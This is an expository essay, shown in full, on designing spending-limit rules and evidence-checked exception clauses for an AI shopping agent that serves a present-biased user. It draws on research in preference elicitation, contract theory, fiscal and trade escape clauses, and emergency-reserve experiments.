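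Dana can remove an obstacle by breaking any one of the four conditions, because all of them have to hold for it to arise. If she leaves a spare key with a neighbour, she has another way in and doesn't need a locksmith. A boiler contract with free call-outs deals with the cost. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's remedies include both preventing the obstacle and weakening the original goal, which is what an exception clause does. Prevention leaves the rule intact and gives the user nothing to argue about in the moment. An agent that asks only about exceptions will miss preventive fixes like the spare key.

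An obstacle tree looks much like a fault tree, so people could overlook the missing branches in a tidy one just as easily as they did in the fault-tree experiments. The method's inventors also meant it for trained analysts. Dana's agent should therefore draw the tree for her, keep an "other" branch under every heading, and use some of the cases the model proposes to fill those branches.

### What language models add

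The idea of using a language model to question people about their preferences, and so specify a task, goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). The study gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a web form should accept. Some people wrote a paragraph. Others answered questions generated by GPT-4, which called for verdicts on invented edge cases, yes-or-no answers, or free-form replies. A few groups labelled ready-made examples. Everyone then judged a fresh set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from their earlier responses.

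The main measure was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. Questioning beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to be sure of the result on stealing bread. People also tended to find answering yes or no, or judging examples, less mentally demanding than writing.

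In the email task, the written paragraphs appeared to make predictions slightly worse than no information did. Li and colleagues noticed that some people had stated rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Dana could similarly insist on "nothing over £50 after ten", then approve a late train ticket. Considering a concrete case lets her see the contradiction while she can still fix the rule.

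The agent might also lead Dana to want exceptions she didn't want before. Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of people whom the model had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no sign of such an effect. But their participants had nothing to gain from any particular answer, whereas Dana likes shopping and so has a reason to favor exceptions that allow it.

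Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones, for example about film genres before directors. They tested it on simulated users with known tastes in film. For Dana, that order would mean asking whether she travels late at all before asking about three-hour delays.

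*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compares ways of storing what a user says. Its system, CLIPR, asks about points that a set of example scenarios leaves open and turns the answers into a short list of written rules. The method of Li and colleagues keeps the raw conversation. Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried both for a kitchen assistant, with up to five questions each. On scenarios like those used to choose the questions, written rules gave the preferred answer 84.0% of the time and the raw conversation 69.5%. On unfamiliar scenarios, the rates were 87.3% and 85.3%, too close to show that either method was better. Participants also rated CLIPR as less effort and less frustrating. Dana's agent should therefore turn her answers into clauses, but she shouldn't expect them to work much better than the raw conversation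 in cases unlike those she discussed.

CLIPR also has a safeguard that suits a precommitment setting. It accepts a change to its rules only if the new version does at least as well on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the check let through 8 of 33 proposed changes. Dana's agent could test each new clause against the verdicts she gave at noon. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume stable preferences and used a fixed preference profile in the user study. Dana's preferences change every night, so only her daytime verdicts should count.

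Answering an assistant's questions can also make people review its recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the brief allowed one. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing a response (55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

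They also missed errors more often on the topics they had discussed, accepting 60% of the responses with an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. So Dana is likely to check the train clause least carefully just after a long exchange about trains. A simple precaution is to show her the finished clause with past orders it would have allowed, and ask whether any should have stayed blocked.

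Extra questions can also produce clauses that fit only the examples. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants described their views on energy policy to an agent, then compared its answers with their own on three imagined scenarios. Small edits fixed some mismatches, but others needed so much detail that the description risked fitting only those scenarios. If Dana's train clause names a route, a rail company and a departure time, she should return to broader wording. According to the paper's title, participation may drive overtrust, which is consistent with what Zheng and colleagues measured.

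### When a clause is worth writing

These steps can produce more exceptions than anyone would want in a rule. A clause is worth writing if

n × L > c + m

where n is the number of times the case should arise during the rule's life, L is the loss that the clause avoids each time, c is the cost of asking about it, and m is the expected cost of misuse. L depends on what the agent would do without the clause. If a wrong refusal would cost Dana £150 and the agent would refuse half the time, L is £75. A good purpose record lowers L by making the agent's guesses better, so it also reduces the number of clauses she needs.

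Suppose the rule lasts a year, discussing each clause takes time worth about £1 to Dana, and each purchase she regrets wastes weekend hours worth £20 to her. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| | Cancelled train | Broken boiler | One-night sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good uses in a year (n) | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | £150 | £400 | £25 |
| Chance of refusal without the clause | 50% | 50% | 100% |
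| Loss avoided in a year (n × L) | £75 | £20 | £150 |
| Cost of asking (c) | £1 | £1 | £1 |
| Expected misuse (m) | £2 | £1 | £360 |
| Write the clause? | Yes | Yes | No |

The cancelled train is an easy case. Once a year Dana is stuck at a station at 11:30 p.m. and needs a taxi or a hotel room. The agent might well mistake this for an impulse purchase made while tired. Dana is unlikely to misuse the exception because the agent can check whether the train ran.

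The boiler clause passes because a failure on a freezing night would do so much harm, even though Dana expects only one every ten years. But the margin is narrow. If she could borrow a heater and the night cost her less than £40, the clause wouldn't be worth the trouble. One false claim a year would also cancel the benefit, so the clause's value depends heavily on its wording and the proof the agent requires. She could cover a failed boiler, a burst pipe and a lost key in one clause on urgent home repairs, and discuss it only once. That would raise n, but it would also make it easier to claim the exception for a minor problem, such as a broken kettle.

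The sale exception fails because Dana would misuse it, although it has the largest benefit of the three and a user who thought only about missed opportunities would write it first. She would use it about 24 times a year and, at her usual rate, regret 18 of those purchases. Shops can also declare a one-night sale whenever they like, which would push the number higher. Dana has already told the agent that she can live with missing any sale.

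These sums belong to the setup conversation and, like any other sums of money, should stay out of Dana's purpose record.

Researchers have built similar calculations into agents to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent with beliefs b about what the user wants considers a question q and works out

NetVoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b) − c

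V(b) is the expected value of the best decision the agent could make now. V_post(b, q) is the value it expects after hearing the reply to q, averaged over the possible replies, and c is the cost of a question. The agent asks the question with the highest result and stops when no result is above zero. A question is therefore worthless if every reply would lead to the same decision, however unsure the agent is. Dana's agent has no reason to ask whether she prefers shoe sales or coat sales if it will refuse both. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

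The formula has no term for misuse. The user in those tests wants the agent to get the answer right and will not try to exploit it later. The agent learns something about Dana from an exception, but the exception also gives her later self a chance to misuse it, so the agent has to account for both effects.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with simulated users. On household planning, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it did so with about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the agent afterwards, asking first often gained nothing. Dana can correct some mistakes this way, because the agent can hold an order until 7 a.m. and ask her then. Setup questions should therefore concentrate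 on purchases that can't wait.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. A developer who wants a thorough setup conversation shouldn't leave the number of questions to the model.

The search for new cases also needs a stopping point. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a failed search for missing information never raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed, and may lower it. The same reasoning suggests that the agent should stop searching once several borderline cases in a row have left Dana's clauses unchanged. The default rules then cover any cases she never considered.

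### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawmakers face the same choice between deciding cases in advance and leaving them to later judgement. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A ban on dangerous driving is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as dangerous. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each requires. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply each time. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, and a standard is better for situations that are rare or too varied to describe.

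In this sense, an exception clause works like a rule, and the agent's use of the purpose record works like a standard. The n in the formula above corresponds to frequency in Kaplow's argument. He also points out that people can follow a law more closely if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. With a clause on cancelled trains, Dana can set off on an evening journey knowing that she won't be stranded.

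Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A rule can be simple or elaborate, and so can a standard. Dana doesn't have to list every kind of repair to decide in advance that urgent home repairs are allowed. An agent that treats a longer list as a better one confuses adding detail with deciding in advance.

One part of his comparison changes when the judge is software. A court case is expensive, but a language model can apply a vague term to a midnight order for almost nothing. The main risks of leaving a case to an agent's judgment are that it will guess wrong or that the user will talk it into an exception. A rare case with high stakes, such as the boiler, may therefore deserve its own clause, even though its rarity is a reason to leave it to a standard.

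Economists have a related explanation for why contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't specify what each party must do in every possible situation. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Dana's setting has all three problems. The third rules out what might seem the most natural exception, "unless I'm not tired", because the agent has only her word for it.

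Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare an AI system's reward function to a contract and argue that it will always be incomplete, however careful the designer is. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same instruction would walk round the vase, although no employment contract mentions it. Courts, customs and shared expectations supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same background knowledge.

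Today's language models can already supply many of the exceptions found in custom and court rulings. Dana's agent can probably work out that she would want a taxi to hospital, and she can confirm that clause in a moment. But it can't learn from custom or court rulings that her mother lives alone 200 miles away, or that the last train home is often cancelled on Sundays. Most of the setup conversation should cover facts like these, which are particular to Dana.

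## Exceptions granted on evidence

A clause on cancelled trains helps Dana only if the agent can tell, at 11:30 p.m., whether the train ran. When she set up the clause, she knew only that the last train sometimes fails on Sundays. If she is standing on the platform that night, she knows whether it ran. But she may instead be at home wanting headphones, with a motive to describe an ordinary evening as an emergency. An escape clause grants the exception only after someone has checked the claim.

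Economists study this problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Their models have a rule-maker, who decides in advance which choices to leave open, and a chooser, who later learns the facts and picks among those choices. For Dana, the user is the rule-maker at setup and the chooser when the decision comes up.

### When nobody can check

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best rule for a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving for later. A number θ (theta) measures how much the person needs to spend now. The two selves value the outcome as follows:

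Rule-maker: θ × U(spent now) + W(saved)

Chooser: θ × U(spent now) + β × W(saved)

U and W convert money into satisfaction, and β is the present-bias factor. Both selves agree on how much a given need matters, but only the chooser sees θ, and her present bias makes her want to spend too much.

Dividing the chooser's formula by β shows that she wants what the rule-maker would want if the need were θ/β. Dana's β is 0.6, so at 11 p.m. she treats a need of 60 as the rule-maker would treat a need of 100. If 100 is the greatest possible need, anyone whose true need is above 60 will ask for more than the rule-maker would ever approve. The rule-maker gains nothing by letting these people spend different amounts, so the best rule holds them all to the same limit. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes such a limit, that it starts to bind somewhat below 60 in this example, and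 that stronger temptation calls for a tighter limit.

Whether a limit with complete freedom beneath it, like Dana's £50, is the best rule depends on how common different needs are. A different rule could let her spend up to £30 or exactly £50, but nothing in between. Someone who would have spent £40 would then spend either £30 or £50. The rule-maker gains from those who spend less and loses from those who spend more. If large needs are much rarer than small ones, most people move down, and forbidding the amounts in between improves the rule.

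The condition rules this out. Let f(θ) be the frequency of needs of size θ, and F(θ) the share of needs no greater than θ. Then F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must not fall as θ rises towards the level where the limit binds. For a smooth distribution, this means a need 1% greater can be at most about (2 − β)/(1 − β)% rarer, which is 3.5% at Dana's β. Many standard distributions meet the condition, and weaker temptation makes it easier to meet. When it fails, no simple limit is best.

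All this assumes that the rule-maker knows how often each need arises. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop that assumption and look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. With a fixed rule, the rule-maker can do no better than grant full freedom when the chooser's bias is small and none when it is large. A random rule does better. It always offers a default amount, always forbids a band just above it, and may permit a higher range whose ends vary at random. In one example, a simpler random rule cuts the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16. Dana has three months of orders to show how often ordinary needs arise, so she doesn't need a random limit, which would be hard to plan around. But she has little evidence of how often the boiler fails, so for that need her position is close to the one in the paper.

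The chooser's own requests can be useless as evidence. Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, considers a chooser who wants more whatever the facts. Without outside information, the rule-maker learns nothing from this person's requests and can only set one fixed amount. Dana is less extreme, since she turns down plenty of things at midnight, but the result still counts against a clause that the agent applies by asking her how much she needs something.

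A contract can sometimes separate real needs from false claims without requiring evidence. *Commitment Contracts* (Bond and Sigurdsson, 2018) finds that this works only if people who want to spend a lot today also place a low value on extra money later. A penalty due later would then hurt someone in real need less than someone pretending. Being stranded tonight doesn't make next week's money less valuable to Dana, so her agent needs evidence.

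### When a check is possible but costly

If an outsider could verify needs for free, Amador and colleagues point out, a contract could simply name the right spending for each one. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, put a price on verification. When the price is low enough and checking is worthwhile at all, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. It has two levels:

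1. The chooser may spend any amount up to a limit without a check.
2. She may ask for a check. If it confirms a need above a second, higher level, she gets the amount that the rule-maker would have chosen knowing the facts.
3. If the check shows a smaller need, she is worse off than if she had not asked.

Needs between the two levels get no exception, because the gain from meeting them is smaller than the cost of the check. Checking every case is never best, however little a check costs, because letting people with the smallest needs take a small amount unchecked costs less than verifying them. Checking the largest needs also prevents everyone else from posing as a person with a large need.

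When checks cost more, the rule-maker may do better to check only mid-sized claims and approve the largest without a check. But this tempts people with middling needs to exaggerate so that they avoid the check. To prevent that, the rule-maker has to promise those who accept a check more than the facts justify. The rule-maker may also have to punish people who ask for a check when their need is small, even though both sides would by then prefer to settle on the right amount.

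Few rule-makers can keep such promises. Once a head office has verified a project's value, for example, it will want to fund the project at that value. Halac and Yared show that if the rule-maker will revise the permitted spending after checking, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checking is worthwhile, regardless of its cost. This version fits Dana better. A developer could program her agent to overpay confirmed claims, but an agent that consults her purpose record will allow the amount the confirmed event requires.

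The chooser then decides when to request a check, and will request one whenever her gain exceeds her share of the cost. If the check costs her nothing, she may ask every night. Halac and Yared note that a rule-maker in this position may want checks to cost the chooser something.

### Where the comparison with one user strains

In these models, the rule-maker can check the evidence and act on the result. The user as they were at setup is no longer there at midnight, so the AI agent has to do both. The agent may misread the evidence or give in to argument, and the models include neither risk.

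Halac and Yared can assume harsh penalties for false claims because nobody who understands the rule ever incurs them. But Dana will sometimes make a false claim anyway, and any penalty would fall on her, the person who wrote the rule. If the agent responds to a false claim by closing the train clause for a month, she could be stranded the following Sunday. A milder response is to refuse all further claims on the night of the false one.

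The models also assume that the chooser knows the truth and may hide it. But at 11 p.m. Dana may sincerely believe that she can't do without the headphones. Checking an outside event deals with self-deception as well as lying, because the result doesn't depend on what she believes. The models also concern how much to spend, whereas many of Dana's decisions are about whether to buy one item at a fixed price. The idea of a second threshold still applies to these decisions, but the condition on frequencies doesn't carry over neatly.

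### What a check is worth to Dana

Let q be the share of claims that are genuine and k the cost of a check, including Dana's time and lost privacy. As before, g is the harm of losing a purchase she had good reason to make, and r is the harm of one she regrets. Without checking, the agent can refuse every claim of a given kind, which costs q × g on average, or allow every claim, which costs (1 − q) × r. An accurate check avoids both losses, so it is worth making when

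k < the smaller of q × g and (1 − q) × r

Two of Dana's eight late purchases a month are justified, so q is one quarter. We assume that a purchase she regrets costs her a fifth of its price, or £20 on a £100 order. We assume that refusing an ordinary justified purchase, such as a train ticket whose fare will rise overnight, also costs her a fifth of the price, while refusing an urgent one, such as a £100 taxi when she is stranded, costs one and a half times the price. The table uses invented costs to show the price above which each kind of check saves more than it costs.

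| Check | Cost | Ordinary purchase | Urgent purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public cancellation notice | £0.20 | £4 | About £1 |
| Find and read a message in her inbox | £4 | £80 | About £27 |
| Ring her landlord at midnight | £20 | £400 | About £133 |

Her rule blocks only purchases above £50, so a public notice is always worth reading. If the evidence for an ordinary purchase is in her inbox, the agent should refuse anything from £50 to £80 without reading the evidence, and check it only for more expensive items. The range from £50 to £80 is the gap between Halac and Yared's two levels.

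For urgent purchases, by contrast, allowing every claim costs less than refusing every claim. With these figures, the agent should approve a £100 emergency locksmith without waking the landlord. But this assumes that a quarter of the claims are genuine. Once Dana notices that nobody rings the landlord about £100, she may report more lockouts, and if fewer than two claims in seventeen are genuine, refusing them all costs less than allowing them all. Easy checks are valuable partly because the agent can make them every time, so Dana never learns which claims will go unchecked.

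### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Governments have used escape clauses in trade agreements for decades. These agreements limit the tariffs a country may charge on imports, and most let a government suspend its limits temporarily under stated conditions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain these clauses by political uncertainty. When leaders sign, they can't predict how hard their own industries will later press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure might abandon the whole agreement, and a government that foresaw this might never sign. Similarly, if a rule strands Dana at a station once, she may delete it the next morning.

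In Rosendorff and Milner's model, using the clause has to impose some burden on the government. Governments invoke the clause constantly if the burden is too light, so the agreement achieves little, and they break the agreement when a shock comes if the burden is too heavy. With a moderate burden, a government can suspend its obligations for one period, accept the burden, and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. Under the main international trade rules, it may have to compensate the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Assembling proof that imports have injured an industry is also a burden. Dana has no trading partner to compensate, so any burden beyond the effort of proving her claim would serve only to deter her.

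Trade law also suggests that when exceptions carry different standards of proof or different obligations, people will use the easiest one. Rosendorff and Milner cite earlier research suggesting that industries file complaints of unfair pricing instead of using the escape clause, because the complaints carry no duty to compensate. If Dana's repair clause accepts a photograph while her train clause requires an official notice, she will claim a repair when she wants an exception. The agent should check the weakest test in the whole set before it accepts any clause.

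In Beshkar and Bond's (2017) model in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, each government may set any tariff below an agreed cap. To exceed the cap, it must carry out a costly investigation that verifies its case. The model predicts lower caps and more use of this escape route where governments are more tempted to raise tariffs. It also predicts lower caps where verification costs less. World Trade Organization data fit the first prediction. In sectors where a country can gain more by raising its tariffs, caps tend to be lower and governments use safeguards, the main escape measure, more often. This is a correlation across countries and products, so other differences between sectors may contribute.

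Governments rarely use safeguards. In 2007, governments across 106 member countries could raise tariffs on 54% of product lines without exceeding the cap, though those lines accounted for only 22% of imports by value. Between 1995 and 2010, they opened safeguard cases on only 0.39% of lines and adopted measures on 0.16%.

The result on quick verification is the most useful one for Dana. A strict limit is safer when the agent can read a cancellation notice in a second, so she could lower hers from £50 to £30 without losing important purchases. A user whose agent can't check anything should set a looser limit.

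### Drafting a clause the agent can check

Germany has made the exception clause in its limit on government borrowing more precise. Halac and Yared report that until 2010 the government could exceed the limit in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could cover most recessions. The current clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve each use, along with a plan for paying down the extra debt. Deciding what counts as unusual still requires judgement.

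Dana's first attempts are likely to describe feelings or importance. The agent can help her replace each one with an event that leaves a record:

| First attempt | Version the agent can check |
|---|---|
| "Unless it's an emergency" | "If the rail company lists the last train to my home station as cancelled" |
| "If something important breaks" | "If my landlord confirms, from the number in my contacts, that the heating has failed" |
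| "If my mother really needs me" | "If my brother confirms that our mother is ill" |

The checkable versions miss some genuine cases. For example, Dana's mother might ring her directly when her brother is asleep. A clause can name two sources and accept evidence from either, but adding a third and fourth would make it easier to find one that supports the exception.

The clause also has to limit what the event permits. In Halac and Yared's model, someone with a confirmed need gets only the amount that the need justifies. A cancelled train justifies paying for a way home or a bed for the night, but not for headphones to make the wait more pleasant. The exception should end when the event does, which may be more than one evening later. In their work on fiscal rules, Halac and Yared study shocks that persist from one period to the next, and a broken boiler is one such shock. If the landlord confirms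 on Monday that the boiler is broken, Dana shouldn't have to prove it again on Tuesday, but the permission should lapse once the heating is back on.

Finally, the clause should settle what happens when the evidence is missing, because otherwise Dana will argue the point at midnight. Her train clause might read:

"If the rail company's live service shows that the last train to my home station is cancelled, book one taxi home or one hotel room, up to £150. If the service is down, book a taxi up to £80 and check the record in the morning. Nobody else needs to approve this, and I can't extend it to other purchases."

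If a purchase can wait, the agent should instead hold the order until the evidence arrives. If the loss could be large and no record exists, Dana can name a friend to decide. The friend has to agree at setup, because a midnight call is a burden.

Checking in the morning can still discourage false claims at night. In Liu's model, the rule-maker funds a project before any evidence exists and adjusts the funding after a review. Those who claim the most get the most funding at first, but the least if the review goes badly. Dana's agent could likewise trust her about the taxi, then suspend the £80 fallback for a month if the record shows that the train ran. She would still have the main clause, so a real cancellation wouldn't strand her. But Liu's model assumes that people weigh both periods equally, whereas Dana at midnight multiplies tomorrow's loss by 0.6, so a later penalty must be about 1.7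 times as large to have the same effect on her.

### Forged and selective evidence

Dana could forward an old cancellation email with the date changed, or have an image generator produce a photograph of a departure board. The agent should therefore fetch the evidence from its source and use anything she supplies only to work out where to look. A fraudster could also send a text message saying that the boiler has failed and a plumber needs £400 at once, which is why the heating clause refers to a number that Dana saved in advance.

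Genuine evidence can mislead too. She might show the agent a notice that the 10:15 p.m. train is cancelled and not mention the 10:45. The clause avoids this by referring to the last train, so the agent must check the whole timetable. She could also cause the event herself. If the clause said "when I receive a cancellation notice", she could book a refundable ticket, cancel it and present the authentic email. As in Germany, the event should be one that the person claiming the exception cannot cause.

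Even a few successful forgeries can make a check pointless. For an ordinary £100 purchase, reading the inbox costs £4 and refusing every claim would lose Dana £5 on average, so the check saves only £1. Three quarters of the claims are false, and each false claim that succeeds costs her £20. If more than one false claim in fifteen gets through, she would be better off with no exception.

Imperfect evidence also makes it more important to fix the tests in advance. Earlier economic work had found that, under certain conditions, a rule-maker who decides how to weigh hard evidence after seeing it does as well as one who commits beforehand. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this result depends on the evidence being perfectly accurate. It is therefore safer for Dana's agent to list acceptable sources at setup than to judge each document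 on its merits at 11:40 p.m. Halac and Yared add that a check may produce no information or a false result. When the result is false, an honest claimant sometimes suffers the penalty meant for a liar, which is another reason to keep penalties mild.

### The privacy cost of checking

Evidence about emergencies is often private. To confirm that Dana's mother is ill, the agent might read family messages that also contain a diagnosis, and her mother never agreed to let it read them. The intrusion can also continue long after the check. Dana expects to use the train clause once a year, but an agent with permanent access to her inbox can read her email every day.

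Public sources avoid most of this, since a rail company's service page reveals nothing about Dana except the station the agent looks up. When the evidence is private, the agent should open only the message she points to, and only when she makes a claim. It can then store the answer and the date without keeping a copy of the message. For an illness, a yes from her brother is enough, and the agent doesn't need to know what is wrong. Dana will sometimes prefer to give up a purchase rather than open a message, and that reluctance helps stop her from claiming an exception every night.

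The agent could also read less by checking a random sample of claims. If it checks one in four, a false claim succeeds three times out of four, so to deter Dana, the penalty for a failed check has to be more than three times what she gains from a success. If the penalty comes later, her present bias raises that to five times. Halac and Yared warn that outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a rule-maker is drawing lots as promised. Random checks therefore suit small claims, where a modest penalty is enough, and Dana should accept a check on every large claim.

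## Exceptions limited by number or cost

An agent can't always check the reason for a good purchase. At 10:40 p.m. Dana remembers that a colleague's mother has died, and she wants £60 of flowers to arrive the next morning. No public record confirms the death, and she may not want the agent to search her messages for it. The agent can let her make exceptions without giving a reason, and either limit how many she makes or attach a cost to each one.

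An allowance is a fixed number of exceptions of this kind. A cost can be money, effort or a wait. With either method, the agent gets no information about whether a purchase was good, so Dana has to judge that herself at the hour when she chooses badly.

### Emergency reserves

The main experiments on allowances concern exercise. In *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, Sharif and Shu (2019) asked students and staff at an American university to record their steps for five weeks. After a first week of ordinary walking, each person received a daily target 20% above their own average. The researchers then randomly assigned the 273 people who completed that week to one of four goals for the remaining four weeks.

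| Goal | Days a week on target | Chance of hitting the target the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Five days a week | 3.11 | 44% |
| Seven days a week | 2.83 | 37% |
| Seven days a week, with two emergency skips each week | 4.00 | 55% |
| Seven days a week, with eight emergency skips over the four weeks | 3.82 | 48% |

A five-day goal and a seven-day goal with two skips a week require the same amount of walking. Yet people with weekly skips hit their target on 29% more days than people with the five-day goal, and on 41% more than people with the plain seven-day goal. No money was at stake. Even the best group averaged only four days a week, one short of the five required.

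Sharif and Shu explain this by saying that a missed day feels like a broken goal, and people who think they have broken a goal often give up on it. In an older experiment they cite, dieters ate more ice cream if they believed the snack before it was high in calories. A skip lets people count a missed day as progress. To test this, the researchers had 903 people look for typing errors in short passages, and made everyone fail the second passage by asking for ten errors when it had only nine. Of those who could cover the failure with an emergency point, 73% went on to the last passage, compared with 63% of people with an equally high goal and no emergency point, and 65% of people with a lower goal. People with the emergency point felt they had made more progress, and those who felt more progress also felt more committed.

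The point helped only when people could apply it after failing. In an experiment with 196 people, 78% of those given this option carried on, compared with 55% of those who had received the same point at the start. Even so, Dana's agent should not offer her an exception whenever it refuses an order. When Sharif and Shu offered people the emergency point in the typing task, 87.5% took it. A walker who uses a skip has already missed the day's target, but offering Dana an exception would invite her to shop. Her agent should tell her the balance at noon and, at night, grant an exception only if she asks for one.

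The name of the allowance may matter too. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Case for Building Wiggle Room into Goals* describes earlier experiments in which Sharif and Shu compared an "emergency" point with an identical "bonus" point. They argue that the word "emergency" makes people reluctant to use the point, partly because they won't have it if they need it later. People also seem to like plans with a reserve. Of 100 people who chose among three diets, 46% wanted the strict one with a reserve, 29% the easy one and 25% the strict one without a reserve.

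*Give me some Slack*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, tried to extend the step study by giving 28 people goals for eating vegetarian meals. The eleven with emergency reserves did not recover from a miss significantly more often than the others. Groups of eight to eleven people could reveal only a very large effect, so the result is only weak evidence against reserves in general. The thesis also suggests that reserves may work only for goals to do something. If so, they would not help Dana, whose goal is to avoid something.

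Dana's situation also differs because the agent enforces her rule, so she has to delete the setting to give up, whereas a walker can just stay on the sofa. The step study had no way to measure that kind of quitting. The study lasted only four weeks after the first, and Sharif and Shu leave open whether reserves keep working for months. They expect a large number of reserves to help less, because people would then try less hard to avoid using them.

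### One allowance for everything unusual

Dana might prefer several small allowances, with one exception a month each for presents, travel, events and things for the home. Each would look modest on its own, but seven studies in *The Exception Is the Rule* (Sussman and Alter, 2012) suggest that the total would surprise her.

In the first study, students predicted their spending for the coming week, then reported what they had spent. On average, they predicted $83 for ordinary expenses and spent $81, but they predicted $39 for exceptional ones, such as replacing a broken television, and spent $70. The second study asked 275 people the most they would pay for various items. People offered more for unusual items, such as champagne or a ticket to a play, when they saw them one at a time than when they saw four together. The way items were shown made no difference for ordinary counterparts, such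 as wine or a cinema ticket.

Sussman and Alter think this happens because people put each unusual purchase in a narrow category, where it seems rare and affordable. When students sorted 30 cards into groups, those with unusual items made 6.9 groups on average and those with ordinary items made 5.7. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller in a budgeting task. In two further studies, people offered more for the same item when the researchers led them to see its category as small. For example, they would pay more for a television after thinking about "home electronics" than after thinking about "items for your home".

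The last study tested a remedy. People chose a friend's birthday present from watches priced at $15 to $75. Those who had first listed occasions in the past year when they gave presents chose watches costing $37 on average, compared with $43 to $44 for those who had listed friends' birthdays or journeys.

With four separate allowances, Dana could make four exceptions a month and see each as the only one of its kind. If she has one shared allowance of two, buying flowers uses up an exception she could have used for a concert ticket. The agent can achieve a similar effect by listing her recent exceptions of every kind whenever she asks for another. Clauses that depend on evidence can stay outside the allowance because she can use them only when the relevant event happens.

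The case for sharing is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the studies recorded what people said they would pay, and only 64 of the 287 students in the first study completed both parts. None of the studies limited how many purchases a person could make.

### Charging for exceptions

Research on making commitments harder to override gives mixed results. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a random 60% set daily time limits for each phone app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, most people could "snooze" the limit and get more time after a randomly assigned wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes. One fifth could not snooze.

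Access to the limits reduced use of six tempting kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of people set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. About 4% used an option to opt out permanently. So a limit can work even if most users have a way round it. But Allcott and colleagues left the comparison of waiting times to a separate paper, so these results don't show whether a 20-minute wait works better than a two-minute one.

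Savers seem to prefer stricter limits on early withdrawal. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, gave 495 American adults $50, $100 or $500 to divide between an account with unrestricted withdrawals and one that restricted withdrawals until a date they chose. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put 39% of the money in the restricted account if the penalty for early withdrawal was 10%, 45% if it was 20%, and 56% if early withdrawal was banned. The difference between the two penalties was not statistically significant, but the increase under the ban was.

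When the locked account paid slightly more interest, it attracted about 60% of the money whatever the penalty. Beshears and colleagues infer that some participants knew they were present-biased and valued a strong lock, while a stronger lock deterred others, who used the account only for the interest.

*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), a study of 46 YouTube viewers who wanted to change their viewing habits, suggests the opposite. Participants used three versions of an app built for the study, each for a week. The Explore version opened with recommended videos. The Focus version opened with a search box and hid recommendations unless the user turned them on. The Switch version let people move freely between the other two. After a session, the app asked participants to rate that session from 1 to 7.

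| Version | Satisfaction | Fit with personal goals |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Switch scored clearly higher than Explore on both satisfaction and fit with goals. Its advantage over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Everyone used Switch last, so familiarity may have raised its scores.

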